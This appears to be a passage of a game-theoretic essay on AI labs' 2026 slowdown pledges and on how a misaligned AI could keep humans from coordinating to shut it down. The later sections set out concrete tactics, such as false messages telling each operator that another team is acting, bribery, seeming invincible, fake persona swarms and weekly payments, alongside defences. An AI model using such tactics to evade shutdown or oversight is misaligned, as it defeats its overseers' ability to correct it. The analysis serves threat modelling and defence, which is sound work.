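In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a three-part plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would admit evaluators too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

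A company that admits evaluators accepts intrusion and risks its trade secrets, while its rivals and the public learn whether it keeps its promises. In an assurance game, learning that a rival is cautious may be enough to make a company cautious too. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, knowing this doesn't change the company's best choice, although in a repeated one such knowledge lets companies retaliate against a cheat. Zvi wrote in December, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, because they had intellectual property to protect.

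Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had taken a more expensive step, postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security had not improved enough by January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time.

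This delay did not depend on what rivals did, but outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still argues that the company moved something, because Anthropic's stock market listing prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The same critic had earlier described a slowdown pledge by Anthropic that depended on every rival as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

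The company also gets some of the benefit. It used the time partly to protect its model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Caution can help with recruitment too. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. These are selective incentives, so a company that would free-ride on a costly pause might still accept a short one.

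### Telling one promise from the other

In the example, a company that would lose 200 in a disaster gets 16 if both companies race and 56 if it races while its rival is cautious. A company that would lose 400 gets −18 if both race and 42 if both are cautious. Either kind of company gains by persuading its rival to be cautious, so either will say, "I will stop if you do," and the rival can learn almost nothing from the promise about which kind it faces.

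A rival can learn more from a first step that requires a larger sacrifice. If stopping briefly were certain to make the rival cautious, a company planning to exploit that caution would give up as much as 40 to stop, and one planning to reciprocate would give up as much as 60. A loss of 50 would distinguish the two, but a loss of 5 would not. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether that was enough to reveal Anthropic's preferences, because they don't know how much business it lost or how much it expected to gain in return. Outside evaluators reduce the need for large sacrifices, because a company gains little from a false promise if its rivals will soon find out.

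The best evidence would be what a company does after its rival has verifiably stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training. If the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's rivals should have continued or sped up. If they were in an assurance game and expected the pause to last, they should have slowed down.

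New models that appeared during the pause tell us little about this, because companies do much of the training months before a release. Rivals had reason to expect OpenAI to resume once it had fixed its security, so even a company in an assurance game might have carried on. A company that did pause may have done so only because it feared a similar accident. Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and a company that follows this advice isn't necessarily responding to anything its rivals have done.

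Google's conduct in the autumn is just as hard to interpret. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next model. But Anthropic did not file its prospectus until 26 October, so the earliest of these releases can hardly have been a response to its contents. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

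Rivals had a clearer opportunity to respond after 30 November. Within hours, according to UA.News, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would do little to hold OpenAI back until its models came close to them, whereas postponing its next training run would have held it back immediately.

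A company could make its conditional promise much easier to test by naming the rivals that had to slow down, saying how long it would wait in return, and letting the outside evaluators decide whether the condition had been met. If it then raced ahead while those rivals waited, everyone would know it had broken its promise. Terms like "every competitor" and "strong evidence" make it much easier for the company to justify going ahead.

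### People who would rather everyone carried on

Some developers would not stop even if everyone else did, and not because they want to exploit the others. Suppose a company thinks AI poses no danger. It expects a payoff of 50 if both it and its rival race, and slightly less if both are cautious, because precautions cost money. It races whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would be worse off if both stopped, so its position fits neither that game nor an assurance game. Promises from rivals won't change its mind, and it will oppose a law that binds everyone, but evidence that the danger is real might persuade it.

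In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi attributes much of the disagreement over slowing down to different views about how fast AI will improve and how dangerous a given level of ability would be. Others agree that AI is dangerous but distrust the proposed remedy. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to Amodei's proposed rules because they relied on trustworthy regulators and would protect established companies from competition. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

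Amodei wants to slow down but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be safe. The first reason would no longer apply if those states stopped too, but the other two would. Zvi wants him to answer the writer Scott Alexander's question of whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would not, neither game describes his attitude to a pause, though one might still describe his attitude to slowing down.

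A government that is behind has another reason to refuse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. Suppose a joint slowdown would leave the country that is behind with 20 of the 100 at stake, while racing would give it an equal chance of winning, worth 50 on average. With the same chances of disaster as before, it would accept the slowdown only if it would lose more than 200 in a disaster. If the loss were smaller, it would prefer to race even if it trusted its rival completely.

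Governments can also punish a company for holding back alone. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast companies should build it, but the Pentagon's tactic resembles that of Weingast's ruler, who robs one group and shares the proceeds with another. Nearly a thousand OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist as well.

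If each company has promised to stop developing AI only if all its competitors stop too, someone who wants development to continue may not need to bribe or punish anyone. They could just persuade one major developer that the danger is small, and the others could then carry on without breaking their promises.

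## Which game people would face against a misaligned AI, and how it could divide them

A company that wants to keep building AI gains if its rivals can't agree to stop. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, might one day gain from human disagreement in a similar way. If it sought power, people acting together might be able to stop it, so it would have a reason to keep them from cooperating.

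Writers on AI have treated parts of this question as a collective action problem. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that cooperation lets people act collectively to rein in power-seeking AI systems. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks whether AI systems could organise themselves well enough to fight, but treats humanity as a single party that bargains or goes to war. Park and Tegmark (2023) address division more directly in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, using a game-theoretic model of conflict to study why people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future harms fight each other, and why a common threat gains by dividing those it threatens.

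Tullock, Weingast and Shadmehr wrote about human rulers, so applying their models to an AI is an inference. Which game people would face depends mainly on how many of them it would take to stop the AI. A few operators might be able to switch it off, the AI might depend on the work or consent of millions, or it might be so strong that nobody could stop it.

### When a few people could stop it

Suppose ten operators can each shut the AI down alone. Whoever does it will anger her employer, which is a tenth as bad for her as letting the AI keep running, so the operators are in a game of chicken.

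If the operators can't talk to one another, each may choose at random whether to act. In equilibrium, acting and waiting are equally good for her, which happens when there is a one-in-ten chance that none of the other nine will act. Each operator therefore waits 77 percent of the time, and there is nearly an 8 percent chance that all ten wait. The same calculation for other numbers of operators gives the following.

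| Operators who could each stop the AI alone | Chance that a given operator acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

Adding people who could stop the AI makes it more likely that nobody will. This changes if all ten must act to shut it down, because they are then in an assurance game, like the engineers who could cut the army's communications.

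An operator also has to believe the AI is dangerous. Suppose she values her own survival at $10 million, thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI's odd behaviour signals a disaster she could prevent by shutting it down, and would lose $50,000 in earnings if she did. The shutdown is worth only $10,000 to her, so she does nothing even if she knows nobody else will act. If a thousand other people face the same danger, the shutdown is worth about $10 million to them in total, but she bears the whole cost.

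### When it needs the work of many

Rulers need soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. A ruler with an AI that could do their work would not need their consent, and neither would a misaligned AI that could do it.

Suppose that a million people do the work that keeps the AI in control, and that it loses control if less than 60 percent of this work gets done. For a revolt to succeed, more than 400,000 people must refuse to work. The next table shows what happens as machines take over the jobs.

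| Jobs done by machines | People still working | Share of them who must refuse | Workers the AI must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | More than 40% | 600,000 |
| 300,000 | 700,000 | More than 57% | 300,000 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | More than 80% | 100,000 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | No share is enough | 0 |

In Shadmehr's model, if personal costs follow a bell curve, the main problem changes from free riding to coordination when success requires more than half the population. Automation would raise the share of people who must refuse, so refusal would go from mainly a free-rider problem to mainly a coordination problem, and eventually become useless.

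This applies only to workers who care about others. A selfish worker is still in Tullock's prisoner's dilemma unless pride or shame gives her a reason to refuse.

### A loss with no date

People could reach the last row of the table without anyone attacking them. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 and contrasted it with a sudden loss of control. Governments and businesses have to listen to people partly because they depend on them. As AI takes over more of the work, governments and businesses could gradually stop listening.

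People may then have no recognised moment at which to resist. Suppose ten people would each resist for a year after losing control of something that matters to them, and resistance succeeds only if at least six resist at once. One objects when an AI takes over hiring at her firm, and another when it starts deciding court cases. If these losses come in ten different years, all ten people resist, but only one at a time, so resistance fails.

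Each loss may also seem too small to fight over. If Anna loses 1 with every step and would lose 5 by resisting, she accepts each step when she judges it on its own. After twenty steps she has lost 20, though she would gladly have given up 5 at the start to prevent them all.

*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Successful resistance would interrupt that progress, so these scenarios can show what happens if people fail to resist together, but not that they would fail.

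### When nobody could stop it

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models don't apply when one side is dramatically stronger, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting. He compares this to people stepping on ant-hills.

If a revolt could not stop the AI however many people joined, Anna would be worse off joining no matter what others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But everyone would also be worse off if everyone joined than if no one did, and there would be no benefit to free-ride on, so the situation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game.

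People may not know whether the AI can still be defeated. Suppose that Anna and Ben are in their assurance game if it can, and that if it can't, joining lowers Anna's payoff by 1 whatever Ben does. If she is 80 percent sure that the AI can be defeated, she joins when she thinks Ben is at least 62.5 percent likely to join. If she is only 50 percent sure, she has to be certain that he will join, and if she is less sure than that, she doesn't join even if she is certain that he will. An AI that depends on millions of workers could therefore gain by seeming invincible, but this would be unwise for an AI that a few operators could still switch off, because it would alarm them.

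### Whether a threat to everyone ends free riding

Park and Tegmark observe that, throughout history, people who shared a threat have found it advantageous to unite against it. Uniting benefits the group, but survival is a collective good, so each member may do better still by letting the others unite. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise argues that free riding leads to too little investment in safety research and precautions "even when all parties recognize the collective benefits".

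Anna may not join the revolt even if her life is under threat. If she values her life at $10 million and again has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the outcome, joining is worth $100 to her, so she still won't join at a cost of $1,000.

A deadly threat can change how much people are deterred by punishment, though. If the AI will kill Anna anyway should resistance fail, then losing her job or going to prison matters only if resistance succeeds. With a 5 percent chance of success, a cost of $1,000 comes to $50 on average, and she joins. With a 50 percent chance of success and the same chance that her joining decides the outcome, it comes to $500, and she leaves resistance to others. People who resist when the situation looks desperate may therefore free-ride once their chances improve. This wouldn't happen with an AI that left people alive but powerless, since resisters would still face punishment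 if they failed.

Apart from this effect on costs, a common threat ends free riding only if people value taking part or if the effort can't succeed without every one of them. Concern for the rest of humanity also reduces free riding, but only while the outcome is in doubt, as in a revolt.

People also have to see the AI as a shared threat. Kokotajlo (2020), looking for precedents for an AI takeover, describes how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports and control trade around the Indian Ocean. He had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies generally outnumbered him, but he gained crucial allies by exploiting local conflicts. Those allies presumably thought their neighbours were the greater danger. An AI might likewise ally with a government that feared a rival state more than it feared the AI.

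### What an AI would want people to believe

If any one of ten operators could shut down the AI on their own, the AI would do best to reassure them all that someone else will act. In the example, an operator does nothing if she thinks a colleague is at least 90 percent likely to act. A false message that another team is already dealing with the problem could be enough to convince her, and the AI could send one to each of the ten.

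Bribery would work badly if any one of the ten operators could shut the AI down, because the AI would have to bribe them all and its first offer might reveal that it is dangerous. Suppose an operator thinks the AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous AI would offer her money to leave it running one time in 10, and a safe one would do so one time in 10,000. After receiving an offer, she should put the chance that the AI is dangerous at about one half. If the shutdown needs all ten operators, however, the AI has to win over only one, or make the others doubt that one of them will take part.

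If the AI depends on many people's work, it gains most by making them doubt that others will refuse to work. If fewer than half of them could stop it by refusing, it could also exaggerate how many are refusing, but it would run the same risk as a human ruler of misjudging how many refusals would stop it.

A misaligned AI could also make selective offers to part of the workforce. In the table, the number of workers it must keep falls from 600,000 to 100,000 with automation, so each job a machine takes over saves it one bribe. If a bribe cost $10,000, the total would fall from $6 billion to $1 billion.

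A misaligned AI has no need to divide people once they can no longer stop it, so one that expects to reach that point gains from anything that delays resistance. If it can keep people arguing about whether it is safe until then, it doesn't have to convince them that it is.

### Speaking to each person separately

The Hong Kong experiment suggested that a ruler who wants to discourage people with news about turnout has to know what each of them expects. An AI that talks with people one at a time could ask them. It could then tell Anna that nobody else will refuse and tell an operator that everything is under control.

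A misaligned AI might also be more convincing than a human propagandist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people each exchanged messages with an AI model or a human stranger. Three measured whether the conversation changed people's opinions on British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised agreement with the policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

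AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It sent an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims persuaded people more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This would help anyone trying to divide people by misleading them about one another's plans.

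When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. A brief effect might be enough to spoil a strike planned for tomorrow, but an AI would have to keep talking to people to hold them back for years.

The participants were also paid volunteers who talked with strangers for about fifteen minutes. Anna may trust Ben, whom she has known for years, more than an eloquent machine. The experiments did not test whether AI could make people doubt one another or keep them from acting.

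*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. But it found no sign that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. An AI might therefore convince Anna that resistance was pointless and still fail to keep her home, or it might keep her home without changing her opinion of resistance.

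### A crowd of people who do not exist

An AI could also impersonate the people whose plans Anna wants to know. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that one operator could run thousands of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to the people they meet, and work towards a shared goal. Such a swarm could make a view look far more popular than it is. It could also tell different communities different stories to stop them from finding common ground, or harass dissidents until they withdrew from public life.

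Suppose 1,000 workers discuss a strike on a forum and 600 say they will refuse to work. Anna will refuse if at least half of the others do. The AI adds 500 accounts that promise to keep working, so only 40 percent of the accounts now support the strike. Anna could correct this figure exactly if she knew how many accounts were fake, but not if she knew only that some were, as in Edmond's model.

Schroeder and colleagues add that some manipulators may even welcome exposure, because it leaves people unsure whom to believe. In an assurance game, this would help the AI, since Anna would discount even genuine promises. But the same confusion would hurt the AI if any one of ten operators could shut it down alone, because an operator who can't believe a message that a colleague is handling the problem has more reason to act herself.

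Most of this is a projection. Schroeder and colleagues describe a human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could overcome some of the limits of such operations. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of autonomous swarms, as distinct from groups of AI personas that people direct, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that such swarms are in wide use. The evidence therefore supports concern about false crowds more strongly than it supports the prediction that an AI could run one unaided and change what a population does.

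### Why people might not believe its promises

An AI might be worse than a human ruler at buying people off. Goldstein argues that AI and humanity would find it hard to make credible bargains because AI's power would keep growing, and each side would expect the terms to change.

Suppose an AI and humanity have to divide 100 between them, and a war would cost each side 10. If each side has an even chance of winning today, people can expect 40 from fighting. Suppose the AI will have an 80 percent chance of winning next year. It could then expect 70 from fighting and would accept no less, which would leave people with at most 30. It may promise today to leave them 50, but next year it will have no reason to keep its word. If people acted as one, they would do better to fight now. But Anna decides only for herself, and she may still prefer that others do the fighting.

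The same problem reduces the value of an offer to one person. If the AI promises Anna 1 every year, starting now, and her discount factor is 0.9, the promise is worth 10 to her if she trusts it completely. If there is an even chance each year that the AI will stop needing her and stop paying, the promise is worth about 1.8. Human rulers break promises too, but they usually keep needing supporters, while the workers in the table can see that machines are replacing them.

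An AI could get around this by paying workers frequently. If it pays them every Friday, they have to trust it for only a week at a time, and they may keep it running until it no longer needs them.

### Defences that fit each case

When any of several operators could stop the AI, an employer can make one of them responsible by name, so that she can't assume a colleague will act. But the AI then has to deceive only one person. If it has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, that is also the chance that nobody acts, which is not much better than the 7.7 percent when ten operators can each leave it to the others. The employer can also name a deputy, who acts whenever she can't confirm that the first operator has. If the AI is equally likely to deceive the deputy, and deceiving one operator doesn't make it easier to deceive the other, the chance that nobody acts falls to 0.25 percent.

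The employer could also promise not to punish anyone for a false alarm. If this halved what each of the ten operators expected to lose by acting, the chance that nobody acted would fall from 7.7 to 3.6 percent.

However, letting any one of the ten operators shut the system down makes mistaken shutdowns more common. If each operator shuts it down by mistake once in a hundred years, it will go down by mistake about once every ten years. Requiring two operators to agree would make mistakes much rarer, and the AI would still have to win over nine of the ten to be safe from shutdown. But each operator would then need to count on at least one colleague to act too.

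Other AI systems might help monitor misaligned ones. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* suggests that cooperative AI systems would be more likely to act together to control misaligned ones. But a hundred copies of one system may provide little more protection than a single copy if the same message could deceive them all.

When stopping the AI takes hundreds of thousands of people, naming one person who will refuse to cooperate with it achieves little. People need a public count of how many will refuse, and proof that everyone counted is a real person. Workers could verify one another in person at their workplaces. Publishing the names would make the count more convincing but would also show the AI whom to threaten or bribe. A trusted union could instead check identities privately and publish only the total.

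Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for suspicious coordination and to submit to public audits. They acknowledge that manipulators would adapt and that platforms can profit from fake accounts because these inflate the activity that brings in revenue. People may also mistake genuine users for bots. A count that wrongly excluded many real workers would discourage the others just as fake accounts would.

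Workers could act on the count by signing a conditional pledge to refuse. If more than 57 percent of workers must refuse, and one in ten who sign won't follow through, the pledge should take effect only when about 64 percent have signed. Unlike the pledge to march in Washington, it should also set a date in advance, since the AI could use any delay to automate more jobs.

People who are gradually losing influence could agree beforehand on an event that would make them act, as Weingast recommends for citizens facing a king. The ten people who resisted in ten different years might instead agree to resist together in the year that machines take over half of some essential kind of work. They would have to choose an event that outsiders could measure, or they would argue about whether it had happened instead of resisting.

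Pledges don't help once the AI can do without everybody, so people would have to keep it from reaching that point. In the example, they could do this by keeping more than 400,000 of the million essential jobs in human hands. This would be costly if machines did the work better or more cheaply. Each employer would save money by automating a few more jobs and would hardly affect the total, so employers would face their own many-person prisoner's dilemma. The AI could exploit this just by offering each employer cheaper labour.
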